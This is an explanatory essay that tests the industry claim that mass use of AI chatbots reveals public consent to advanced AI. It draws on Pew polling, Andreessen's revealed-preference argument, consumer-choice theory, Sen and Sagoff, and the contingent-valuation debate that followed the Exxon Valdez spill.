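# Does using AI products show consent to advanced AI? Mass adoption against opposition in the polls

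## The claim that using AI means accepting it

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are consumer AI products that answer in conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by May 2026 it had a billion monthly users, according to an estimate by the market analysis firm Sensor Tower (reported in *MIT Technology Review* and cited in the press digest *Media Monitor*, 2026). Several of the companies that make chatbots also say they want to build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks (some polls call it "superhuman AI"). In polls, majorities want governments to slow AI down, regulate it or prohibit superintelligence. Some people in the industry reply that usage is better evidence than polls, because people's actions show what they want.

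One survey found both mass adoption of AI and opposition to it, which seem to conflict. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, questioned 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, all members of a standing panel that it uses to represent the adult population. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. This includes 24% who use them every day, 4% almost constantly, and 25% who use them several times a week or less. The comparison with 2024 is a little loose because Pew previously asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, which would have counted somebody who tried ChatGPT once and gave up. The real growth is therefore probably larger than 16 points.

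The same people are pessimistic about where AI is going. Most (63%) said that AI is advancing too quickly, while 19% thought the pace about right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% were unsure. Only 16% expect AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expect a negative one, 31% expect good and bad in equal measure and 13% don't know. This is in line with the polls showing hostility to AI in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), though those expecting harm are not a majority. People are a bit less pessimistic about their own lives, where 23% expect a positive effect and 31% a negative one.

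Gottfried and colleagues note that younger Americans stand out for their use of AI, and adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%). Yet 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to be bad for society, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49 and 37% of those aged 50 and over. The under-30s are also the most pessimistic about how AI will affect them personally. Similarly, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports from Gallup's work that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to fear more for the future.

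Comparisons between groups don't show that the same people both use AI and worry about it. Gabriel Weinberg (2026), in *No, everyone is not using AI for everything*, cites Gallup figures showing that 31% of Gen Z use AI only monthly or every few months and 19% never use it. So about half of that generation rarely or never uses AI, and in principle the users and the pessimists could be different people.

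Some adults must both use chatbots and think that AI is advancing too quickly. If 63% of adults say that it is, 37% do not say so. Even if all of that 37% used chatbots, they would account for only 37 of the 49 percentage points of adults who do. That leaves at least 12% of all adults, or about a quarter of users, who use chatbots and also think that AI is moving too fast. The real overlap is almost certainly much larger, since this minimum assumes that everyone who is content or undecided about the pace uses a chatbot. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, *MIT Technology Review* also considers it unlikely that the two attitudes belong to separate groups.

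### Andreessen's argument

Marc Andreessen gave the clearest statement of the industry's reply on 7 January 2026, in *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook*, an episode of The a16z Show. The podcast belongs to Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm he co-founded, which invests in AI companies. The interviewer asked whether society's readiness for AI was keeping up with its spread. Andreessen began by saying that new technologies have set off panics for 500 years. He listed the printing press, the fear of automation behind Marxism, a 1964 committee of prominent Americans who warned the Johnson administration about machines and jobs, and more recent scares over outsourcing and robots. He counted today's AI pause letters among these panics, mentioning one "that Prince Harry headlined". That was very likely the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which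 Harry signed.

Andreessen then argued from usage, saying that social scientists can learn what people think by asking them or by watching them. In economics, a stated preference is what a person says they prefer when asked, for example in a poll. A revealed preference is what a person's choices show they prefer among the options they had. Andreessen said polls of American voters show "a total panic", but "if you watch the revealed preferences, they're all using AI". He gave examples of people pasting an argument with a boyfriend or girlfriend into ChatGPT to ask what the other person is thinking, photographing a skin condition, or getting a report finished in time for Monday morning. He concluded that "they love this technology", and he expects behaviour to win out over what people tell pollsters.

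He also gave a reason to discount the polls. He said that people have opinions about all kinds of things and express them heatedly when given the chance, but act more calmly and rationally.

"All" is wrong as a description of Americans, about half of whom did not use chatbots a few weeks after he spoke. If using ChatGPT reveals a preference for it, then not using it should reveal a preference too, and on that reading the public split almost evenly. It is fair to reply that many non-users haven't got round to trying a chatbot or don't know what it could do for them, but that means behaviour needs interpreting before it shows a preference, which is true of users as well.

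Pew's respondents were favourable about AI on some questions and unfavourable on others. In the same survey, 30% of adults said that chatbots help their productivity and 5% that chatbots hurt it, while 71% said that AI will make their personal information less secure. People who only wanted to vent about AI would presumably have been negative throughout. Andreessen's theory may still explain some of the negativity when pollsters ask for a general verdict on AI, but it does not explain why people separate what AI does for them from what they expect it to do to society.

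The speed of adoption is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it looks, because AI is so easy to try. As Andreessen himself said earlier in the interview, "You couldn't download electricity", but "you can download AI". Billions of people already have smartphones and mobile broadband, so a new chatbot can reach them at once. When trying something takes a minute and is free, many people will do it out of slight curiosity. Revenue is better evidence than downloads. Andreessen pointed to AI companies whose sales are growing faster than in any wave he has seen, and to consumer subscriptions at $200 or $300 a month, and people who pay that much plainly want the product.

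He said that people in Silicon Valley should be very respectful of the public's worries and have a real obligation to explain themselves, so he was not telling the industry to ignore the polls. But his argument rests on a forecast that everybody will be glad to have AI in 20 years, or perhaps in one. He may well be right, but a prediction that people will approve later is not evidence that they agree now, and he conflates the two in the interview.

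### A weak form and a strong form

The claim that using AI means accepting it has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that use shows people value the products and would resist losing them. The strong form is that, by using AI, the public has consented to what the companies are doing, including what they plan to build next.

Many people accept something like the weak form, including critics of the industry. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, quoted the technology writer Anil Dash, who agrees in substance with "virtually every common critique of AI" but objects to the critics' tactics. Dash argued that scathing criticism has done nothing to slow adoption, and that AI apps sit at the top of the app stores because "individual people are choosing to download them". He also granted that much of the adoption comes from default bundling, in which companies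 build AI into software people already have. So even he thinks part of the usage reflects the companies' choices more than the users'.

According to *Media Monitor*, *MIT Technology Review* similarly holds that many people dislike AI and yet cannot get enough of it. It compares AI with social media, which billions joined while the backlash grew, but sees more room this time for consumer choice and regulation, citing more than 2,100 AI bills in US states. If that is right, the second half of the weak form, that people would resist losing the products, is of little use to legislators, because very few of the proposals people argue about would take the products away. A prohibition on superintelligence, for example, could leave every current chatbot on the market.

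The strong form is harder to attribute to anyone. Critics of the industry describe it as common and try to refute it, but Andreessen and Dash both stop short of it, and neither uses the word "consent". Andreessen comes closest when he cites usage in response to polls and pause letters. The fact that people love ChatGPT answers a pause letter only if it is evidence of whether they want a pause, and he leaves the listener to supply that step. Much of the claim's appeal is probably that a speaker can assert the weak form, which is hard to deny, and leave an audience believing the strong one.

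### Four steps from use to consent

Getting from a person typing into ChatGPT to a public that has agreed to superintelligence takes four inferences:

1. Using a chatbot shows that the person finds it worth having.
2. Finding the product worth having shows approval of the companies that make it.
3. Approving of the companies shows acceptance of the pace at which they are developing AI.
4. Accepting the pace shows consent to superintelligence.

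The weak form of the claim requires only the first of these, plus the guess about resistance, while the strong form requires the last. A defender of the strong form could skip approval of the companies, since a person can detest a firm and still want its research to go ahead, but would then need another way to get from liking a product to accepting the pace of AI development.

Pew's survey largely supports the inference that people who use chatbots find them valuable. About six in ten chatbot users (30% of adults) say that chatbots help their productivity. Nearly as many say that chatbots keep them better informed (28% of adults, against 5% who say the opposite). Views on creativity are more mixed, with 21% reporting help and 11% harm, and most users see no effect either way on their happiness or their relationships. Andreessen contrasted asking people about AI with watching what they do,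 but the two agree on whether chatbots are useful, the question on which usage is the most direct evidence.

Some kinds of use are weaker evidence of acceptance, though. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work, but that figure includes both people who sought the tool out and people whose employers expect them to use it. Similarly, 60% of adults read the AI summaries that search engines put at the top of results without anyone requesting them.

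In general, valuing a product is weak evidence that someone approves of the company behind it, whether or not the product is AI. The podcast's interviewer unintentionally gave a counterexample by describing a man in the next seat on a flight who was furious with United about the delay and dictated a complaint letter to ChatGPT while still on board.

Polls on AI show a similar pattern. About six in ten of Pew's respondents lack confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) likewise found that many people use AI regularly, including for health questions and budgeting, but dislike AI companies and their leaders and think they have too much influence over lawmakers. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, *MIT Technology Review* argues that people are frustrated less with the technology than with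 companies' efforts to push it into every part of life. In an essay that Willison (2026) recommends, Nilay Patel attributes AI's unpopularity to a habit in business of treating the world as something to automate, which leaves people who think this way detached from everyone else. Both explanations are interpretations rather than measurements, but under either one, a person could consistently like an AI product and resent the company that makes it.

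**From approval to acceptance of the pace.** The gap between usage and opinion is widest on the pace of AI, at 63% to 2% in a population where half use chatbots. The best argument for inferring acceptance from use is that subscriptions fund the next model and high usage draws in investors, so users help set the pace whether they like it or not. Somebody who knows this and keeps paying bears some responsibility for the result. But helping to cause something is different from accepting it, and one person who cancels a subscription changes the pace by too little to notice. Users can only choose whether to have a chatbot at the speed AI is already going, because nobody has offered them the same chatbot with slower development.

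The last inference, from accepting the pace of AI development to accepting superintelligence, is the hardest to support, because superintelligence does not yet exist and may resemble today's chatbots very little. Andreessen's interview gives a reason to doubt it. He said he is very sceptical that the products people use now will keep their present form in five or ten years, and that new research papers amaze him every day with capabilities he would never have anticipated. He makes his living by judging where the technology is heading, and someone who uses ChatGPT to finish a report has far less to go on. That person could keep using ChatGPT and also sign the letter that Prince Harry signed without being inconsistent.

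## What a choice reveals in economic theory

Andreessen's term "revealed preferences" comes from the theory of consumer demand, where it has a narrower meaning than watching what people do. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938. At the time, economists explained purchases by assuming that people maximise their utility, or satisfaction, but nobody could measure utility or define it independently of the purchases. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), Samuelson recalled that theorists argued in a circle. Whatever people did must have maximised their satisfaction, or they would not have done it, so the theory came to mean only that "people do what they do".

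Samuelson wanted a claim about maximising that evidence could refute. If a shopper buys a bundle of goods x when she could have afforded a different bundle y, her purchase reveals that she prefers x to y. One purchase cannot refute anything, but two can. The weak axiom of revealed preference is the rule that someone who has revealed a preference for x over y must not reveal a preference for y over x by a later purchase. Write p₁ for the prices when she buys x, p₂ for the prices when she buys y, and p·x for what x costs at prices p. Then the axiom is:

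If p₁·y ≤ p₁·x, then p₂·x > p₂·y.

In other words, if she passed over y when she could afford it, she should buy y only when x is out of reach.

Suppose a student has $60 in January for cinema tickets and paperbacks, which cost $10 each, and buys four tickets and two books. Two tickets and three books would have cost only $50, so she has revealed that she prefers the bundle she bought. In February tickets go up to $15, and she spends her $60 on two tickets and three books. Her choices are consistent, because January's bundle would now cost $80. But if tickets had instead fallen to $5, books had risen to $20, and she had spent $70 on two tickets and three books, she would have violated the axiom, because January's bundle would have cost only $60. No unchanging ranking of the two bundles fits both purchases.

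The theory is mainly a test of consistency, but it also produces a ranking. The ranking covers only the choice set, the options open to a person at the moment of choosing. The student might have loved five tickets and five books, but they would have cost $100 in January, more than she could spend, so we can't tell from her purchase how much she wanted them.

### What a chatbot user can choose

Someone deciding whether to open ChatGPT can use it, use a competitor or do without. The AI companies' plans are much the same in each case, just as the price of a cinema ticket is the same whether or not the student buys one. Leaving aside the choice between brands, there are four possible situations:

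| | Labs pursue superintelligence | Labs do not |
|---|---|---|
| Person uses a chatbot | A | B |
| Person does not | C | D |

The person can choose only between A and C, so using a chatbot reveals a preference for A over C. A preference for superintelligence would be a preference for A over B, and nobody has been able to choose B.

An enthusiast might rank the four options A, B, C, D, and an opponent might rank them B, D, A, C. The opponent's favourite is a chatbot without superintelligence, and he would rather give up chatbots than have the labs go ahead. Offered only A or C, both choose A. An observer who sees only that they use chatbots cannot tell the enthusiast from the opponent, and watching a billion such people would not help.

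The choice set is arguably wider than this, because a person with the hardware and some know-how could download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can run on their own computer, and pay no lab anything. Choosing that option on principle would reveal something, but it wouldn't move anybody into the right-hand column of the table, because the labs would carry on.

Users together do affect the labs' plans. If everyone cancelled their subscriptions tomorrow, the labs would lose the revenue that pays for much of their research. The public as a whole may therefore have a choice even though no individual does, but people never make that choice together. Their separate decisions can produce a result that almost all of them dislike.

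### When everyone uses a product and everyone would ban it

An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's choice that falls on other people. Suppose a product is available in a town of 1,000 people. Using it is worth 100 to the user, and each person's use costs each resident, including the user, 0.3.

Whatever the others do, a person who uses the product gains 100 and bears 0.3 in costs from their own use, so they are 99.7 better off than if they didn't use it. Everyone therefore uses it. But each person then bears 300 in costs from all 1,000 people's use, which leaves them 200 worse off than if the product did not exist. In a vote, all 1,000 would choose to ban it.

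Everyone in the town is acting rationally and consistently with what they say. Each person prefers using the product to being the only one without it, but prefers a town where nobody uses it to one where everybody does. Anyone who quit alone would be worse off, because they would still bear 299.7 from everybody else's use and get nothing in return.

Sales revenue would not reveal the cost that falls on everybody either. Each resident would pay up to 99.7 for access, so a seller could take in nearly 99,700 from a product that leaves the town 200,000 worse off in total.

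In general, let N be the number of people, b the benefit to each user and c the cost that each person's use imposes on everyone. If m people use the product, a user ends up with b − cm and a non-user with −cm. Starting to use it changes a person's position by b − c, so everyone uses it if b > c. If everyone does, each person ends up with b − Nc, which is worse than nothing if b < Nc. Therefore, everyone uses the product and everyone votes to ban it, without contradiction, whenever

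c < b < Nc.

In the example, this is 0.3 < 100 < 300. Such a situation is a collective trap, in which each person gains by using a product but most would prefer that nobody had it. Economists have found evidence of such traps in social media.

The claim that use shows acceptance would hold if b > Nc. If each person's use cost each person 0.05 rather than 0.3, the total cost to each would be 50, and all 1,000 would be 50 better off with the product. They would use it and vote to keep it. The spillovers could also be benefits, for example if subscriptions paid for research that led to cheaper medicines for everybody. Then c would be negative, and people would gain more than their usage shows.

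The 0.3 is an assumption, and nobody has measured the corresponding figure for chatbots. In a large population, even a tiny figure can leave everyone worse off than if nobody used the product. With a billion users who each gain $100, this happens if one person's use costs each of the others more than a ten-millionth of a dollar, which is too little for anyone to notice or for a researcher to detect. The example shows that everyone can use a product that everyone opposes, but not that this is true of AI. In reality, people also differ in what they gain and lose. Each would compare their own b with their own Nc, so the vote could come out anywhere from unanimous approval to unanimous opposition, with everyone still using the product.

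The model also assumes that the harm grows with each additional user, which fits some worries about AI, such as a flood of machine-written text, better than it fits worries about superintelligence. Suppose instead that the labs will build superintelligence no matter how many people use chatbots, and that a person expects to lose 1,000 as a result. They end up at −900 if they use a chatbot and −1,000 if they don't, so they use it, and would do so however large the expected harm. If they could vote to stop superintelligence and keep the chatbot, they would end up at +100. This person opposes only what the labs plan to build next, so even a vote against chatbots would misrepresent what they want.

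### Whether people have one set of preferences

The town's residents had a single, selfish ranking of outcomes, and their choices still gave the wrong impression of it. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that real people are more complicated than that. *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If both stay silent because they follow a code of honour, each has acted against his own selfish ranking, and an observer who inferred that ranking from his silence would get it wrong.

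Sen's later example of the last apple is simpler and also violates the weak axiom, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains. A dinner guest politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but he would have taken that same apple if there had been two. His choice between the apple and nothing reverses, although his taste for apples hasn't changed.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. A person acts from sympathy if learning that others are being tortured upsets him and he acts to feel better, and from commitment if he acts because torture is wrong, even though acting leaves him worse off. Because people can act from commitment, what a person chooses is not always what is best for that person. Sen wrote that choice may be "a compromise among a variety of considerations", of which one's own welfare may be only one (quoted in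 *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012).

Sen's main complaint was that economists gave each person a single ranking and took it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise what he thinks should be done, and describe what he actually chooses. Sen wrote, in the passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), that a person who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Andreessen conflates the last two when he takes what people choose as evidence of what they think should be done about AI.

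The philosopher Mark Sagoff applied a similar distinction to environmental policy. *The Economy of the Earth* (1988) argues that people sometimes act as consumers, who ask what they want for themselves, and sometimes as citizens, who ask what the community ought to do. Sagoff described buying drinks in disposable bottles because returning the other kind was a nuisance, while urging his state senator to outlaw disposables. He also asked his students about Disney's plan for a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few of them expected to visit the valley if it stayed wild, and many more would have gone to the resort, but nearly all of them thought building it would be wrong.

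On the externality account, the students might have objected to some harm the resort would do them, and enough compensation would have changed their minds. Sagoff thought they were instead judging what was right, and that it makes no sense to ask how much they would accept to change a judgement. Similarly, someone who opposes superintelligence because of the risk to their own job might drop their objection for a large enough payment, whereas someone who thinks no company has the right to build it would not. Usage data cannot distinguish between these two people either.

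Sagoff's division is probably too neat, since people buy fair-trade coffee and vote for lower taxes on themselves. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued in *Democracy and Decision* (1993) that a single vote almost never decides an election, so voters can support noble causes without expecting their vote to lead to any personal sacrifice. This is a good reason not to treat the citizen's view as the true one and the consumer's as a lapse. But the argument applies to users too, because one person's subscription affects the labs' plans about as little as one person's vote affects an election. If somebody uses ChatGPT and votes against superintelligence, it is not obvious why the first choice should count for more.

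Other philosophers accept Sen's criticism but not his remedy. Daniel Hausman writes in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005) that economists should keep a single notion of preference and study the many factors that shape it. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), he defines a preference as a person's overall comparison of the options, based on everything they care about, and restates his view that revealed preference theory is "completely untenable". Erik Angner and Francesco Guala, among others, have disputed that view. Hausman argues in part that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo drinks poison because he believes that Juliet is dead, so his choice does not show that he prefers death to life with her. Similarly, someone who uses a chatbot and has never connected it with superintelligence reveals nothing about their attitude to superintelligence,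 whichever theory of preference is right.

### Choices that are bad evidence about the chooser

The weak form of the industry's claim, that people who use AI value it, is easier to defend, but it still has exceptions. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's actions, from normative preferences, which reflect the person's actual interests. The two often coincide, but the paper lists five circumstances that make a gap more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits arrive at different times.

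Retirement saving is the standard example of passive choice. Many more employees contribute to the same pension plan when their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out than when they have to sign up. If staying enrolled revealed a preference for saving, then not signing up would reveal a preference against it, and employees who accept either default would hold both preferences.

All five apply to AI to some degree. The AI summaries at the top of search results are a clear case of passive choice. Few people could work out what their use of a chatbot contributes to, so the choice is complex. AI companies also market their products heavily. A chatbot helps with a report now, while any harm from the technology may come years later. Limited experience is a weaker objection than it was in 2023, because many people have now used chatbots for years.

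Beshears and colleagues propose six ways of getting closer to people's real interests, and most of them still rely on behavioural evidence, but of a better kind, such as decisions that people have to make actively or the choices they settle into after long experience. They include the average of many people's choices because individual mistakes can cancel out, according to an extract in Healthcare Economist's *Revealed Preferences* (2008). That works for random mistakes, but a chatbot that a company has built into everyone's phone pushes everyone the same way, and averaging over a billion people would not remove that effect.

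Reported preferences are also among the six. Healthcare Economist quotes the recommendation that economists should "allow self-reports to have some standing", since they reveal something about people's goals and values. This leaves open how much weight a poll deserves against a purchase, but it rules out discarding polls altogether.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Defenders of revealed preference have good reasons to distrust what people say they want. Answering a poll commits respondents to nothing, and they may give little thought to a question they had never considered. Economists have long disputed whether surveys can measure what people value at all. A regular user, by contrast, has tried the product and keeps spending time or money on it. Beshears and colleagues' approach gives extra weight to choices made after long experience. By that standard, daily use of chatbots is good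 evidence of what they are worth to the people who use them.

No one has comparable experience of superintelligence, however, so the argument from experience supports users' judgment of the product but does not extend to the labs' plans. The argument from cost is also weaker for chatbots than for most goods, because many people use the free versions.

Murray Rothbard, an economist of the Austrian school, took a stricter view in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*. He held that economists should deduce desires only from "the real actions", and he refused to count a bystander's dislike of other people's exchanges unless the bystander had shown it by acting. On this view the town's cost of 0.3 does not count, since nobody's purchases show it. But no purchase could show it, because the market offers no way to pay for other people's abstinence. People could instead show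 it by campaigning, signing a letter or voting, which are also actions. Rothbard also criticised Samuelson for assuming that preferences stay constant over time, and thought that an action demonstrates a preference only at the moment of acting. A defender who follows him can say that people want today's chatbot today, but cannot infer that they approve of what the labs will build in 2030.

The strongest reply is that someone who really feared a catastrophe would stay away from the companies they thought were causing it. In the town, a person who quits loses 99.7 and achieves almost nothing, so a selfish resident would never quit. But people aren't entirely selfish, as Sen insisted, and some boycott products at a real sacrifice even when one boycott makes no difference, as vegetarians do at every meal. If hardly anybody boycotts chatbots, that is some evidence that the fear is shallow.

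How strongly chatbot use counts as evidence that someone doesn't fear AI depends on how many fearful people would refuse to use chatbots. Suppose 30% of the public seriously fear an AI catastrophe, half of them refuse to use chatbots, and everyone else uses one. Then 15 out of every 85 users, or about 18%, have this fear. If only a tenth of the fearful refuse, the figure is 27 out of 97, or about 28%, and using a chatbot is almost no evidence that a person isn't afraid. The second case seems closer to how people respond to other shared risks, as plenty of people who are frightened of climate change still fly. Fear can also lead people to use AI, since a copywriter who expects it to take her job has more reason than most to learn to use it.

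A company could test the question more directly by selling an equally good chatbot for $5 a month more, with a binding promise never to build superintelligence. Every sale would show that the customer cared about the promise. Low sales would not show that few people cared, because each buyer would pay the extra $5 for a safer world that benefits everyone. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. Samuelson argued in 1954 that markets cannot get people to reveal how much they want public goods, because each person does better by pretending to care less and letting others pay.

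## The dispute over whether surveys can measure what people value

If markets cannot show how much people want a public good, the obvious alternative is to survey people. Economists' fiercest argument over whether the answers mean anything followed an oil spill.

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. To seek compensation from Exxon, the state and federal governments needed a dollar estimate of the damage. Jerry Hausman, an economist at MIT, and two co-authors used people's behaviour to estimate that the recreation lost in the Sound was worth $4 million. Richard Carson, an economist who worked on the governments' side, helped to run a survey that put the public's loss at about $3 billion. Carson compares the two figures in *Contingent Valuation* (2012).

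Most of the gap comes from people who had no plans to visit the Sound but still cared what happened to it. Economists call this passive-use value, the value people place on something they never use. They say it "leaves no behavioral trace", because nobody buys anything to express it. Even so, a federal court ruled in 1989 that polluters could owe compensation for it.

Similarly, no purchase expresses the wish that nobody builds superintelligence. A driver angry about the Alaska oil spill could have avoided Exxon's petrol stations, just as somebody worried about superintelligence can cancel a ChatGPT subscription. But the number of customers Exxon kept would have been a poor measure of the harm to the Sound.

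The two cases differ, though. Much of the fear of superintelligence is about people's own jobs or safety, which is not strictly passive-use value. Other people would object even if they expected to be fine themselves, as Sagoff's students objected to the ski resort, and their objection is much closer to passive use. More importantly, the oil had already reached the beaches and scientists could count dead birds, while the harm from superintelligence is a forecast that experts dispute. This makes surveys harder to design, because respondents need to know what they are voting on.

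### The Exxon Valdez survey

Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something no market sells, such as an unspoiled coast. The values are contingent on the scenario the interviewer describes. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes a study done for the state of Alaska. The researchers spent 18 months on the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Professional interviewers then questioned 1,043 people across the United States face to face, with a response rate of 75%.

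An interview took 40 minutes, and nearly half of that went on explaining the situation. Interviewers showed maps and photographs. They said that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that it threatened no bird species with extinction, and that scientists expected the populations to recover within three to five years. Then they described a plan to prevent a second spill of the same kind. Two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, by which time all tankers would need double hulls. Oil companies would pay a one-time tax, and so would households. The interviewer read out some respectable reasons for voting against the plan, for example that it would protect only one part of the country, and asked how the respondent would vote if it cost their household a given amount. The researchers assigned one of four amounts to each household at random:

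| One-time tax | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

Everybody then got a follow-up question at a higher or lower price. Carson and colleagues fitted a curve to all the answers and estimated a median of about $30, meaning that half of households would pay at least that much. Multiplying this by the number of English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion. Wherever they could, they made the choice that gave a lower estimate. They counted "not sure" as a vote against, showed no pictures of oiled birds, and used the median although the mean was about $97. Totals based on the mean range from $4.9 billion to $7.2 billion.

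Another organisation repeated the survey two years later and got almost identical results, though that doesn't show that people would really have paid. Exxon settled for $1 billion, on top of more than $2 billion it spent on clean-up and restoration. The Coast Guard later set up an escort system much like the one in the survey, and consumers have paid for it through higher oil prices.

The table also shows how a poll can mislead by leaving out the price. Respondents favored the plan by more than two to one at $10 and rejected it by a wide margin at $120, though only the price had changed. A pollster who asked only whether the government should prevent another spill would probably have found support above 67%, but would not have learned how quickly it falls as the price rises.

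### The NOAA panel's conditions

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency that had to write rules on damages from oil spills, convened a panel to advise on whether such surveys were reliable enough to use. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics, chaired it. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, listed conditions that a reliable survey should meet. The main ones were:

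- a random sample with few refusals, and interviews in person or perhaps by telephone, but not by post;
- an accurate description of the programme, with checks that respondents understood and believed it;
- a question in the form of a referendum, with a vote for or against the programme at a stated price;
- a question about what people would pay to prevent the harm, because they tend to exaggerate what they would accept as compensation for it;
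- reminders that the money would no longer be available for other things, and that similar undamaged places exist;
- an explicit option not to answer, and a follow-up asking people why they voted as they did;
- answers that respond adequately to the size of the harm.

Where it was unclear which design was right, the panel wanted researchers to pick the one that would give a lower figure.

The referendum format has two advantages. It is familiar, since Americans vote on things like school bonds, whereas hardly anyone has to name a dollar value for a coastline. It also removes the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the escort ships are worth $50 to a household. The household does best by voting yes if the price is $30 and no if it is $60. But if an interviewer asks for the most it would pay, the household can say $5,000 and pull up the average without having to pay it.

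The panel was much less confident about ordinary questions on attitudes. If the interviewer offers "don't know" as an answer, nearly a quarter of people choose it on most such questions, but the same people pick a side if it isn't offered. Fewer people agree with "forbidding" something than with "not allowing" it, though the two mean the same. Opinions on gun control vary enormously depending on whether the question is about handguns or all guns, and about registration or a ban. Arrow and colleagues accepted that real referendums have most of these problems too. They argued that people still treat referendum results as evidence of what voters want, so a survey that imitates a referendum doesn't have to be free of these problems either.

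They thought that hypothetical questions tend to overstate what people will pay, but that a survey that met the conditions could still be a "starting point" for argument in court.

### Embedding and warm glow

Both sides had a stake in this dispute. Alaska had funded the survey, and Carson has worked for governments on damage claims for many years. Exxon sponsored the research in a critical volume that Hausman edited, and according to an article in the magazine *Choices* (1993), Exxon and the oil industry's trade association also commissioned work from a consulting firm. But the critics' arguments don't depend on who paid for them.

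Diamond and Hausman (1994) argued in *Contingent Valuation* that without a market price to check the answers against, a survey must be internally consistent to be credible. They knew of no survey that had passed the necessary tests. The main problem was the embedding effect, in which people offer similar amounts for goods that should differ in value. In the best-known example, which the NOAA panel called very striking, respondents said they would pay as much on average to save 2,000 migratory birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000.

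One explanation is what economists call a warm glow, the pleasure of having done something good. Saving some birds may feel almost as good as saving a hundred times as many. If respondents are paying for the feeling, their answers show that they approve of the cause, but not how much they value it. This could be a more serious problem for surveys than exaggeration, which researchers could correct for.

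By 2012 Hausman had become more critical of these surveys. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, Hausman (2012) wrote that respondents are often "inventing their answers on the fly". He proposed a test in which researchers would ask one group what they would pay to save Prince William Sound. They would tell a second group that it had already been saved, and ask what they would pay to save a fictitious Prince Andrew Sound. They would ask a third group about saving both. The first two amounts should add up to the third, but Hausman expected all three to be about the same, though he did not run the experiment. He also complained that supporters of the method blame each failure on a badly designed study and then promise that the next one will be better. Until they solved these problems, he thought, such surveys should have "zero weight in public decision-making".

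Instead of surveys, Hausman proposed that experts work out what it would cost to restore the environment, and added that the political process could also produce a decision. He did not suggest that people's purchases could settle what a coastline is worth. In 1994 he and Diamond had described the choice as one between relying on Congress with a survey and relying on Congress without one. Somebody who agreed with him might well ignore polls about superintelligence, but would leave the decision to legislators and have no reason to consult ChatGPT's user numbers instead.

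In the same issue, Carson pointed out that respondents in the bird study had also heard that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 were "about 2%", so an ecologist might have seen little difference either. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study with 1% and 10% of the population, people offered considerably more to save the larger share. Carson had earlier found 30 tests in which people's answers did depend on the size of the good. In two large surveys, one about DDT deposits off Los Angeles and the other about a conservation zone in Australia, people valued the larger programme almost twice as highly as the smaller one.

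These results refute the claim that respondents inevitably ignore size. They don't show that people adjust their answers by the right amount, which would be hard to show because nobody knows what that amount is.

Carson replied that the adding-up test is difficult because it asks people to imagine that they have already received one thing and paid for it. He also cited an experiment in which students failed the test with coffee and pizza. This is a good defence of surveys, because if people are inconsistent even about pizza, embedding is a poor reason to trust purchases over surveys. But it also means that purchases are less reliable evidence of settled preferences than economic theory assumes.

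The dispute continues. *From Hopeless to Curious?*, a 2013 reply to Hausman, aimed only to show that dismissing the method was unwarranted. Whitehead (2024) was still defending himself against critics who had run an adding-up test in 2015. They had accused him of a dozen mistakes, and he accepted one.

### How much people exaggerate

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay or do and what they actually pay or do. The NOAA panel reviewed several early experiments on it. Norwegians said they would pay significantly more to join an environmental organisation than they paid when they had the chance. In a study of two Montana rivers, more people offered money to maintain the water flow when the offer was hypothetical, but those who did pay gave about as much as the others had said they would. Surveys overestimated how many strawberries people would buy, sometimes by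 as much as 50%.

A meta-analysis by Murphy, Allen, Stevens and Weatherhead (2005), which Carson summarises, found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments of 1.35, so people in the typical study overstated what they would pay by about a third. A few studies found much larger overstatements, which makes the mean much higher.

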